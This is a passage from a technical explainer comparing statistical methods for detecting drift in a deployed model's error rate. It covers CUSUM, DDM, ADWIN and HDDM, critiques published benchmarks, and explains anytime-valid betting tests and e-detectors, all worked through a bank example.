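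If the bank's model made 100 errors in its previous 1,000 predictions, STEPD would give a warning at 7 errors in the last 30 and signal drift at 9. A window this short can find large changes quickly, but if the error rate rises only to 15%, any given window has less than a 3% chance of containing 9 or more errors. STEPD is close to a p-chart with overlapping batches of 30 and a baseline that keeps changing.

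HDDM chooses the dividing point from the data. *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds* (Frías-Blanco, Campo-Ávila and colleagues, 2015) describes two versions. HDDM-A, which the paper recommends for abrupt changes, uses plain averages. It stores the number of predictions and errors so far, and the same two counts at the point where the average plus a margin for sampling error was lowest. That point resembles DDM's minimum, but HDDM-A's margin is much wider early on, so a low early error rate that is due to chance is less likely to become the reference. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) describes a second pair of counts for the highest point, which lets the method track decreases as well.

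HDDM-A signals if the error rate since the dividing point exceeds the rate before it by at least

ε = √[½ × (1/n + 1/m) × ln(1/α)],

where n and m are the numbers of predictions before and after. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. To cover every distribution, it has to allow for the most variable one, a coin toss with variance 0.25. The bank's errors have a variance of only 0.09, so the margin is wider than necessary. With 10,000 stable predictions and α = 0.001, the default drift setting in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.HDDM A*, a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 1,600 predictions to cross it.

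HDDM-W replaces the plain averages with EWMAs and is meant for gradual change. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows observations to have different weights. Frías-Blanco and colleagues prove that for an EWMA with weight λ, the sum of the squared weights approaches λ/(2 − λ). With the defaults in scikit-multiflow's `HDDM_W`, λ = 0.05 and α = 0.001, two such averages have to differ by about 42 percentage points before the method signals drift. After a rise from 10% to 15% they differ by 5 points on average, so the bank would almost never get an alarm. It would need a much smaller λ, as with any EWMA of single predictions.

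ADWIN (adaptive windowing) tries many dividing points. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). It keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages on either side of each possible cut. For a window of n results with n₀ on the older side and n₁ on the newer side, the averages have to differ by at least

ε = √[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)],

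where δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts at each step. If they do, ADWIN drops the oldest results and checks again, until no cut shows such a difference. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, and its average serves as an estimate of the current error rate. A system can retrain its model on the cases that remain in the window.

ADWIN stores only totals for blocks of results, with older blocks covering more results, and tests only the cuts between blocks. This is faster than storing every result and testing every cut, and memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

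The formula above is so cautious that, with δ = 0.002 and 10,000 stable predictions before the rise to 15%, the difference takes about 5,300 predictions to cross the threshold. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore suggest a less strict formula for practical use, which accounts for the variance of the errors and makes a smaller correction for testing many cuts. It would need only about 1,000 predictions, but the proof no longer fully covers it because it relies partly on a normal approximation.

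### What does each method guarantee?

An ARL0 and an α don't measure the same thing, even though users choose both to limit false alarms.

| Method | The user sets | What this controls |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a known baseline | limit H | the average wait for a false alarm |
| DDM | 2 and 3 standard deviations | no stated false-alarm rate |
| EDDM | ratios of 0.95 and 0.90 | no stated false-alarm rate |
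| STEPD | p-value thresholds | roughly, the chance of a false alarm in one test |
| HDDM-A | α | an upper bound for one comparison at a dividing point fixed in advance |
| ADWIN, original formula | δ | an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm at each step |

ADWIN's bound on false alarms follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If nothing has changed, the averages on either side of a cut differ by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)). Substituting the formula for ε makes this δ/(2n). There are fewer than n cuts, so the chance of a false alarm at a given step is less than δ.

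The bound applies only to a single step. Over t steps, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as tδ, so the bound guarantees only that ARL0 is at least about 1/(2δ). With δ = 0.002, that is 250 predictions, little more than a day at the bank. The actual ARL0 is probably much longer because the bound is so conservative, but the user can't calculate it from δ.

The false-alarm guarantee for HDDM-A also does not cover the algorithm as it runs. Frías-Blanco and colleagues prove that a comparison of two samples gives a false alarm with probability at most α, but the algorithm chooses where to split the data after looking at it and repeats the test after every prediction. They also bound the probability of missing a change. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 predictions and then 15% for 5,000, a comparison that splits the data where the rate changed misses the change with probability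 at most 12%.

The CUSUM's guarantee is more directly useful to someone who has to answer the alarms. If the baseline is right, the analyst can choose the average time between false alarms, such as a year. Among all charts with the same ARL0, the CUSUM also has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting the shift it is tuned to. But both properties depend on knowing the error rate in advance. The bounds for HDDM-A and ADWIN don't, which is an advantage just after retraining. Those bounds do require independent errors, as do the usual CUSUM limits.

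DDM's settings don't correspond to a particular false-alarm rate, so its tendency to raise false alarms can appear to differ between studies. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) ranks it among the detectors that limit false alarms, but in *What Changed* (2026) it raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. An analyst using DDM on a fixed model should simulate its run lengths at that model's error rate, as with ECDD.

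### Why do papers on drift call DDM a control chart?

DDM, with its binomial standard deviation and limits at two and three sigma, resembles Shewhart's p-chart. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) classes both DDM and HDDM as "control charts", which it defines as methods that use the binomial distribution to set confidence intervals for the error rate. HDDM doesn't fit that definition, because it was designed to work without assuming a distribution. The paper puts the CUSUM under "sequential analysis", although engineers have called it a control chart since the 1950s.

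Other papers classify the detectors differently. Khan and Sadaoui put DDM, EDDM, STEPD and the EWMA method of Ross and colleagues under statistical process control, while Wares and colleagues group DDM with the CUSUM as "statistical" methods. *Learning with Online Drift Detection* describes a detector based on Hoeffding's inequality as drawing on ideas from process control. Roberts's geometric moving average is now called the EWMA, but *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) puts the two names in different families, listing the geometric moving average with the CUSUM and the EWMA with DDM.

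These labels can mislead readers of the benchmarks. A poor result for "control charts" may be a result for DDM, which has neither a baseline period nor a chosen ARL0. That result may be weak evidence of how a p-chart or CUSUM with a fixed baseline would have done on the same errors.

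## Which methods do better in direct comparisons?

Any detector can find changes sooner by raising more alarms, so a comparison is hard to interpret unless all the methods give false alarms equally often. Few published comparisons meet this condition. Many don't count false alarms and instead measure how accurate a model is when it is retrained after every alarm.

### Kuncheva's tests with swapped labels

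Kuncheva's 2009 study tested several methods on 28 data sets and created each change by swapping class labels. The SPRT had a mean rank of 1.11, where 1 is best, compared with 2.86 for the Shewhart chart and 3.04 for DDM.

In an accompanying simulation with batches of 50, however, the SPRT gave a false alarm every 1,068 observations on average and the Shewhart chart every 20,022. The SPRT therefore gave about 19 times as many false alarms. A Shewhart chart set to allow that many would also detect changes faster. The next table shows this for a p-chart with batches of 50 and a model that is normally wrong 10% of the time.

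| Alarm raised at | Average predictions until a false alarm | Average predictions to detect a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 errors | 15,400 | 173 |
| 9 errors | 860 | 72 |

If the p-chart's limit is lowered until it gives about as many false alarms as Kuncheva's SPRT, the p-chart's detection delay falls by more than half. The ranking may therefore partly reflect where the limits were set.

Swapped labels also turn a mostly right model into a mostly wrong one, so the ranks are weak evidence of which chart would first detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%.

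### ECDD and its rivals at matched false-alarm rates

Ross and colleagues compared ECDD with Kuncheva's SPRT method and with the paired-classifier method, which compares the current classifier with one trained only on recent data. To try to equalize the false alarm rates, they set all three methods to an ARL0 of 100 and then 600. The simulated streams were 100 or 400 observations long, and the two classes swapped places halfway through. Each result is an average over 10,000 streams.

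Classification accuracy was almost the same with all three detectors. With an ARL0 of 600 and a change after 200 observations, a linear classifier without a detector was right 52% of the time. With any of the three detectors, it was right 71–72% of the time on one type of stream and 90–91% on the other. The differences between detectors were statistically significant, but with so many simulated streams, even a trivial difference would be.

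The best ARL0 depended on how soon the change came. Compared with an ARL0 of 600, an ARL0 of 100 gave accuracy up to five percentage points higher when the change came after 50 observations, but up to two points lower when it came after 200. Each false alarm discards training data, and a longer stable period leaves more time for false alarms.

The match was probably not exact. The preprint's table of ECDD limits has rows for 100, 400 and 1,000 but not for 600. The preprint also describes the two ARL0 values as twice the number of observations before the change, which gives 100 and 400, so the real setting may have been 400.

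Matching the other two methods was harder because the same settings give different false-alarm rates on different data. With the same linear classifier, paired-classifier settings that gave an ARL0 of 600 on one type of stream gave only 285 on the other. On real data, where nobody knew when changes occurred, Ross and colleagues couldn't match the methods, so they reported each method's best result over many settings, and all three tied.

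### Does higher accuracy mean better detection?

One of those real data sets covered the Australian electricity market, with 45,312 half-hourly records. ECDD raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 70% to 86%, and it did best with an ARL0 of 100, the lowest value tried. At that setting, it would raise about 450 false alarms over the whole data set even if nothing changed. Ross and colleagues took the result as a sign that changes were frequent. *CD-MOA* (2013), a paper on software for evaluating change detection, cited the same result as an example of how accuracy can improve when a detector gives many false positives.

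Albert Bifet developed this objection in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He argues that accuracy after retraining is a poor measure of a change detector, and shows that even a "detector" that doesn't detect changes can improve a classifier's accuracy. The reason is temporal dependence. For example, if prices rose in the last half-hour, they will probably rise in the next one. A classifier that has just restarted has been trained only on the latest records, so its predictions tend to repeat the latest outcomes, which makes them often right on such data.

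*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compares drift detectors with two rules that don't check for change, using 11 real or partly real streams. One rule resets the classifier at fixed intervals, usually every 60 records, and the other has no classifier and always predicts the last label seen. The table shows accuracy on three of the streams. The classifier is naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and it kept learning in every version that used it.

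| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects (abrupt changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 82.4% | 79.3% | 61.2% |
| Naive Bayes with ADWIN | 82.3% | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| Naive Bayes, reset every 60 records | 86.3% | 81.5% | 54.2% |

Resetting on a fixed schedule beat both detectors on the electricity and forest data. Simply predicting the previous label again was more accurate on the forest data than every other method in the study. That approach helped little on the insect data, where both detectors beat the fixed schedule by at least seven points. Detection can therefore be useful for retraining, but a gain in accuracy on the electricity data is not evidence that it is.

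The detectors did even worse in comparison when the researchers changed the classifier. They retrained two random forests, which combine many decision trees, at fixed intervals, one on recent records and the other on all records so far. They updated two forests designed for data streams, one with built-in drift detectors, on the same schedule. One of the two retrained forests was the most accurate on all 11 streams.

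Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods in June 2026, mostly drift detectors with their default settings, and scored them by the AUC of the retrained models. They rate EWMA and EDDM best overall among the five detectors they class as process control. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one case at a time, all five have a plain average AUC between 0.63 and 0.66 over the eight data streams. FTDD, a detector based on Fisher's exact test, averages slightly higher than EWMA, so the order depends on how one averages the results.

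A more basic problem is that the AUCs may not show which detector gave its alarm at the right time. On four of the six artificial streams, most detectors left the model with an AUC close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while an adaptive random forest scored above 0.9. The models may have failed to learn the new pattern even after a well-timed alarm. Khan and Sadaoui knew when the changes occurred in these streams, but they don't report delays or false alarms.

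### A benchmark with 14 detectors

The largest comparison that measures detection directly is *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which Vitor Cerqueira and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026. They used seven real data sets with between 8,563 and 100,000 records. To remove any changes already in the data, they shuffled the records, then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. They used four kinds of change:

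- randomly dropping many cases of one class
- relabelling one class as another
- putting the input columns in a different order
- dropping every case in which one input exceeds its earlier median

Each could arrive at once or gradually, and the researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of data set and change. A Hoeffding tree made the predictions and learned from every case, with no label delay. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of records after the change was complete, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the data set. Any other alarm counted as false. The main score was F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of changes detected:

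F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed changes.

To choose a detector's settings for one data set, the researchers tried 30 random combinations on the other six and kept the one with the highest average F1. This way, they didn't tune a detector on the data used to test it. The table shows some of the average F1 scores for sudden changes.

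| Detector | One class relabelled | Cases of one class dropped | Columns reordered | Cases dropped by input value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| EWMA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

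STEPD and SEED, a 2014 detector that groups results into blocks, were the most consistent. But when changes were gradual, most of SEED's alarms were false, with a precision between 9% and 33%. EWMA and Page-Hinkley ranked near the bottom in almost every setting. Tuning didn't help either method, so Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that both have "fundamental limitations rather than suboptimal defaults".

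That conclusion holds only if the search included settings at which the EWMA and CUSUM charts work. If it holds, it would matter to anyone choosing a control chart, because these two are the standard tools for detecting small, lasting changes.

### Did the search include workable settings?

CUSUM scored much higher than the Page-Hinkley test on two of the four changes. Since Page-Hinkley is itself a CUSUM, the gap must come from a difference in set-up, most likely the forgetting factor, which the researchers varied for Page-Hinkley but not for CUSUM.

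The search tried 42 combinations of this factor, from 0.5 to 0.999, and the alarm threshold, from 30 to 2,000. If the benchmark's software, CapyMOA, applies the factor to the sum at every step, as scikit-multiflow does, 32 of these combinations could never raise an alarm. Each prediction adds less than 1, so with a factor a the sum could never exceed 1/(1 − a). A factor of 0.9, for example, would keep the sum below 10, and the lowest threshold is 30. If the error rate rose by 20 percentage points and stayed there, the sum would settle near 0.2/(1 − a), which would be high enough to raise an alarm in only about four of the 42 combinations. The search left out scikit-multiflow's default factor of 0.9999.

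CUSUM had no forgetting factor in the search, but its thresholds were high, from 50 to 2,000. The bank's CUSUM has a limit of about 14 on this scale. For CUSUM to reach a threshold of 300 within the longest allowed delay of 2,500 records, the error rate has to be at least 12 percentage points higher throughout. For a threshold of 2,000, it has to be 80 points higher.

Such high thresholds are even less suitable for a model that keeps learning. Suppose a change raises the tree's error rate from 20% to 40%, which then falls steadily back to 20% over 400 predictions as the tree learns the new pattern. The change causes about 40 extra errors, so the expected sum never reaches 50. With an allowance of 0.025 and a limit of 21, the expected sum reaches the limit after about 150 predictions. If the baseline is known, this chart gives a false alarm only about every 70,000 predictions. STEPD would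 also detect the change easily, because a window of 100 results would soon contain about 17 extra errors. Short bursts of errors like this would explain the results for reordered columns, where STEPD detected 92% of the sudden changes and CUSUM detected 2%.

Another test in the benchmark also suggests that Page-Hinkley's low scores don't reflect a fundamental limitation. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated one experiment, relabelling a class in the electricity data, with five types of classifier. With the boosting method OzaBoost, Page-Hinkley had an F1 of 0.78, equal to STEPD and just behind SEED at 0.82. With the other four classifiers, its F1 was between 0 and 0.06. Page-Hinkley can therefore detect such changes when the errors follow a suitable pattern.

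### Which EWMA chart did the benchmark test?

The search never varied EWMA's control limit, because CapyMOA's version has no setting for ARL0. The researchers could vary only λ and the length of the start-up period, during which the chart can't raise an alarm. They tried seven values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.9, but not 0.2, the only value for which Ross and colleagues calculated their published limits. If CapyMOA uses those limits, they didn't fit any λ in the search.

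The recall figures are further evidence that something was wrong. A chart with an ARL0 of 400 raises false alarms so often that, averaged over the seven data sets, at least one would fall within the allowed period in about 95% of trials. The benchmark's EWMA had a recall of 10% or less for every kind of change, so it must have raised no alarms most of the time, unlike ECDD with its usual settings.

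The start-up period may be the reason. The search had no limit to adjust, so lengthening the start-up was one of the few ways to reduce false alarms, especially if the software repeats the start-up after each alarm. The search included start-up periods of up to 10,000 records, which is longer than the smallest data set.

The benchmark also includes a second EWMA chart under its old name, the geometric moving average (GMA). For GMA, the search did include an alarm threshold. Its recall for sudden changes was 97% to 100%, but its precision was only 5% to 8%. The first EWMA chart rarely raised an alarm, while GMA raised alarms constantly. Poor limits would produce both failures, so the results are little evidence about exponential weighting.

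### What does an F1 score reward?

A detector that raised an alarm at every record, without looking at the data, would never miss a change. Its precision would equal the allowed period's share of the stream, which for sudden changes averages 5.5% over the seven data sets, and its average F1 would be about 0.10. EWMA and Page-Hinkley score lower than this for every sudden change, and CUSUM scores about the same for a relabelled class. GMA's scores are also close to it. For gradual changes in which cases were dropped by input value, GMA had the best average rank of all 14 detectors, although about 93% of its alarms were false.

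F1 also depends on how long the stream was stable before the change. A chart that gives one false alarm and then detects the change has an F1 of 2/3. If the stable period is twice as long, the same chart will give about two false alarms and its F1 will fall to 1/2. Cerqueira and colleagues prefer F1 to the mean time between false alarms because the mean time varies with stream length. It does vary when measured on short streams that end or change before many false alarms occur, but not when measured on a stable stream simulated for as long as necessary. F1 doesn't solve the problem, because the false-alarm rate that gives the best F1 depends on the length of the test.

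The scoring also treats every injected change as something to detect. Dropping cases of one class or with high values of one input may leave the error rate unchanged or lower it. A chart designed to find a rise in errors should not signal in those cases, but the benchmark counts this as a missed change. These two kinds of change make up half the test, and the F1 scores don't show how often they made the model worse.

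Shuffling removes clusters and weekly cycles, which cause many false alarms on real streams. This makes the benchmark easier in one respect, but it also means the results can't show which detectors handle those patterns best. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with the instant labels, and say they mainly aimed to establish a way of testing detectors, not to find the best one. For a model that keeps learning, their results are reasonable evidence for SEED and STEPD over the other detectors as configured. The benchmark didn't include a CUSUM or EWMA chart with a fixed baseline and a calculated limit, so the results don't show how such a chart would compare.

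### Detectors as alarms for a fixed model

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) used a setting closer to the bank's, with fixed models. It trained classifiers on the first part of each stream, never retrained them, and tested for drift in later batches. It measured how late the first correct alarm came, how many unchanged batches raised an alarm, and how often a detector missed the change altogether.

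ADWIN did best on sudden changes. On three artificial data sets, each generated ten times, it signaled in the first changed batch and raised no false alarms. DDM and EDDM missed the change in all 30 streams, and the HDDM version that uses plain averages missed it in 24. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms but signaled much later.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because each data set provided only 20 unchanged batches, two from each artificial stream. A detector that gives a false alarm in one batch out of seven on average still has about a 5% chance of giving none in 20. For a bank that tests weekly, that rate would mean a false alarm every seven weeks on average.

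When a change took 10,000 or 20,000 records to complete, the detectors based on error rates sometimes raised an alarm in every supposedly unchanged batch. The paper treats these as false alarms and doubts whether such detectors are usable in practice. But a change can't affect batches that came before it began. It is more likely that the data generator spread each gradual change around its midpoint, so the longest changes had already begun in the first two batches. If so, some of the alarms were early detections.

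On the electricity data, the expected change was in the week of 2 May 1997, when a wider electricity market opened. ADWIN signaled in that week but not in the two before it, while EDDM and both versions of HDDM signaled in all three. On the flight-delay data, the change was the start of the weekend. The best result, from ADWIN with naive Bayes, still included a false alarm on one of the two preceding days. The classifiers had been trained on only a Monday and a Tuesday, so Wednesday and Thursday flights may really have differed from the training data.

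The paper concludes that the detectors "are not fully reliable when used as alarming systems". This is fair for the settings tested, but each stream had only two unchanged batches, which is too few to estimate how often any of the detectors would give a false alarm over a year.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Detectors that use only the error stream can be compared fairly without a classifier. A computer can generate a stream of zeros and ones with a known error rate, run every detector on it, and adjust each detector's limit until all have the same ARL0. For the bank, that ARL0 might be 69,000 predictions, or about a year.

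Detectors have to be tuned separately for each error rate, because a setting that gives the right ARL0 at 10% errors may not do so at 2%. Detectors without an adjustable limit, such as EWMA in CapyMOA, would need one. If a detector can't reach the chosen ARL0 at any setting, that is a useful result.

Two methods with the same ARL0 can still differ in when their false alarms occur. DDM is prone to false alarms soon after a restart and becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, while a CUSUM with a fixed baseline has a nearly constant false-alarm rate. The comparison should therefore also report how many runs give a false alarm within, say, the first month.

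The simulated changes should include small and gradual ones, such as a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, because almost every method detects large, sudden ones quickly. They should also begin after stable periods of different lengths, since a running baseline becomes more reliable with time. If one method gets a baseline period, the others should get the same data, and the analyst should estimate the baseline from it instead of giving any chart the true error rate.

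The researchers could then repeat the test with clustered errors and weekly cycles taken from real models. Running it with the original limits would show how much the false-alarm rate rises, and rerunning it with limits adjusted to restore ARL0 would show how quickly the charts still detect changes.

For each method, the results should include the median detection delay, the longest tenth of delays and the share of changes not detected within a period that matters to the user. Fixed models and models that keep learning need separate tests, because a fixed model's errors stay high after a change, while those of a model that keeps learning may soon fall.

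If an alarm is meant to trigger automatic retraining, accuracy after retraining is a legitimate measure of the whole system. The system then has to be compared with retraining on a fixed schedule, using the same number of retrainings and the same amount of training data. Katz made such a comparison for forecasting models and found that using alarms to time the retraining brought no gain.

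## Can the chance of ever raising a false alarm be bounded?

A control chart with a finite ARL0 will almost surely raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. If it had even a 1% chance of never raising one, the average wait for a false alarm, which is ARL0, would be infinite. A daily chart with an ARL0 of 370 days has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/370)³⁶⁵, or about 63%, of raising a false alarm in its first year. Over five years the chance is more than 99%.

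*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that if a method has any chance of never raising a false alarm, its ARL0 is infinite. The user therefore has to choose between a finite ARL0 and a bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if that chance is at most α for every acceptable process.

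If monitoring has an end date, an ordinary chart with a higher limit can bound the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the bank will replace its model after five years and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm before then. Its p-chart would need a limit of 40 errors instead of 33, and would take 30 days instead of 3.3 to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. Its Bernoulli CUSUM would need h = 11.1 instead of 6.5, and would take 4.2 days instead of 2.3. The CUSUM slows down less because each extra unit of h nearly triples the wait for a false alarm but adds only about 80 predictions to the detection delay.

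### A stake that should not grow

Without an end date, the bank needs an anytime-valid test, which it can check after every observation while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set bound. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each prediction, bets 1/18 of the money on the model being wrong. The odds are 9 to 1, which is fair if the error rate is 10%. An error multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 17/18, so the average multiplier is

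0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 17/18 = 1.

If the error rate is below 10%, the gambler loses money on average. If it is 15%, the average multiplier is 1.028 and the money tends to grow.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1/b chance of ever reaching $b. If the gambler stops on reaching $b, the expected amount at any time t is still at most $1, because no stopping rule can make the game favourable. A gambler who has reached $b by time t still has at least $b, so b × P(reached by t) ≤ 1. This holds for every t, so the bound covers the whole future. If the alarm is set at $20, the chance of ever raising it while the error rate is acceptable is therefore at most 5%.

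The logarithms of 1.5 and 17/18 are 0.405 and −0.057, the same amounts the bank's CUSUM adds. The logarithm of the gambler's money is therefore the CUSUM's sum without the reset at zero.

Without the reset, a late change takes a long time to detect. If the error rate is 15% from the first day, the money reaches $20 after about 260 predictions. While the error rate stays at 10%, the logarithm of the money falls by 0.011 per prediction on average. After 50 stable days it is near −109, and if the error rate then rises to 15%, the alarm takes about 46 days. After a stable year, it takes almost 11 months.

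### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply anytime-valid methods to a model's risk (its average loss). They use a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. An ordinary confidence bound has its stated error probability only at one sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed an ordinary bound with a 10% error probability as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

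Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's original risk from labelled held-out data.
2. As labels arrive, update a lower confidence bound on the model's risk in use.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm is false if the true increase in risk is within the tolerance. The method works for any bounded loss, whatever its distribution.

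Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits by giving it distorted images, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digit, which looks like the mildest distortion to a person, was consistently harmful, while motion blur and added zigzag lines were not. A chart of the inputs might have flagged all three.

The tolerance and the uncertainty in the original risk both raise the alarm level. In their simulations with 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured risk. With that margin and a tolerance of five points, the bank's alarm level would be 17.5%, so a rise to 15% would normally not trigger an alarm.

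When the risk can vary over time, the method tests the average risk since deployment. Suppose the bank's error rate is 10% for 100 days and then 20%. The average reaches 17.5% only after another 300 days. The method is therefore better at detecting a model that performs badly from the start, for example in a new hospital, than at detecting a later change. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, who add guessed labels to true ones, also test the average risk since the start.

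*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the current risk instead, using a betting process that raises an alarm when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. It runs this process for many possible decision thresholds and signals that the model needs updating when no acceptable threshold remains. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same alarm level for AI agents. The operator can check for an alarm after each tool call or batch of runs and, if there is one, stop the agent or pass the task to a person.

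Another way to detect later changes is to start a new test at every observation. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that this gives an ARL0 of at least 1/δ. With δ = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm, so a bank that wants one false alarm per 69,000 predictions has to set δ to 1/69,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also adapts confidence sequences to later changes, and its method detects larger increases in risk sooner on average.

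### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale doesn't require us to specify an acceptable error rate, which the gambler above needs to know. It tests whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like the gambler's money in a fair game.

Each case gets a score, such as the model's loss on it. The method ranks the new score among all scores so far and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If nothing changes, the values of p are independent and uniformly distributed. The gambler can bet on high values, for example with a bet that multiplies the money by p + ½ each time. A p of 0.9 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p of 0.1 by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 when p is uniform, so Ville's inequality applies.

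*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes these martingales for deciding when to retrain a model. On wine-quality data, three of them reached about 10⁷⁰ after the change. Without a change, the chance of reaching such a value is at most one in 10⁷⁰. The martingales grew fastest for the learning algorithm whose accuracy suffered most. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the martingales can also respond to harmless changes and depend heavily on the choice of score. Using the model's loss as the score and betting only on high values of p reduces this problem.

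Vladimir Vovk also turned the method into a CUSUM, which divides the gambler's current money by its lowest past value. If the chart raises an alarm when this ratio reaches γ, its ARL0 is at least γ. In logarithms, the chart measures how far a total has risen above its lowest point, as the Page-Hinkley test does. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) explains that conformal methods are appealing because the usual CUSUM makes strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

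New scores join the comparison group and soon look ordinary, as they do with a running baseline. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if the change comes at a fixed time, no method can both bound the chance of a false alarm for every possible distribution and be certain to detect every change. A stream that changes after 100 cases differs from one that always had the new distribution only in those first 100 cases, and waiting longer doesn't provide more cases from before the change.

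Starting a new bet at every observation, instead of betting $1 once, also reduces the delay in detecting a change after a long stable period. The starting stakes add up to at most $1, so Ville's inequality still applies, but the newest bets haven't lost money during the stable period. A simulation compared the two methods on normally distributed data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, with each method having at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Monitoring continued after the change for five times the length of the stable period.

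| Stable observations | Detected with one bet from the start | Detected with new bets | Median delay with new bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | not detected |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Each row comes from only 50 streams, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 28% in the first row shows how much the method depends on a long stable period.

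### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use bets to guarantee an ARL0 without simulation. The gambler gets a new dollar before every observation and starts a new bet with it. With the bank's multipliers, L = 1.5 after an error and 17/18 after a correct prediction, the total is

Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

No bet is favourable while the error rate is acceptable, so the expected total M at an alarm is at most the expected number of dollars received. One dollar is received per observation, so this is also the expected number of observations up to the alarm, which is ARL0. If the alarm is raised when M reaches 69,000, ARL0 is therefore at least 69,000.

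This sum is the Shiryaev-Roberts version. Another version uses only the most successful bet, Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), and its logarithm is essentially the bank's Bernoulli CUSUM. On that CUSUM, the guaranteed limit of 69,000 corresponds to h = 11.1, far above the 6.5 the bank needs. The real ARL0 would be about 7 million predictions, or a century, and the delay after a rise to 15% would be 840 predictions instead of 460. For the sum, the same limit gives an ARL0 of about 80,000 and a delay of about 510. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the user can't calculate a tighter limit.

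They also simulated a rise in the rate of ones from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL0 of 500. A CUSUM with an exact limit that was given the new rate had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A likelihood-ratio chart that estimated the new rate took 124. The e-detectors' delays were in between, although they were given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%. They cover this range by averaging many bets of different sizes, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

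E-detectors offer little beyond simulation when each prediction is simply right or wrong. If the chance of an error never exceeds 10%, whatever happened before, a CUSUM gives false alarms no more often than it would if errors were independent and had a chance of exactly 10%, which the bank can simulate. E-detectors are more useful for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1 and have an unknown distribution. If the acceptable average loss is m, the multiplier for a loss X is 1 + λ(X/m − 1), where λ is the fraction of the money bet.

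Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the winning margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results had no stable distribution to simulate. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and set the ARL0 to at least 1,000 games. After LeBron James returned to the team in 2014, the sum signaled an improvement in March 2015. The CUSUM version, with the same limit, did not signal it until February 2016.

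### Which changes deserve an alarm?

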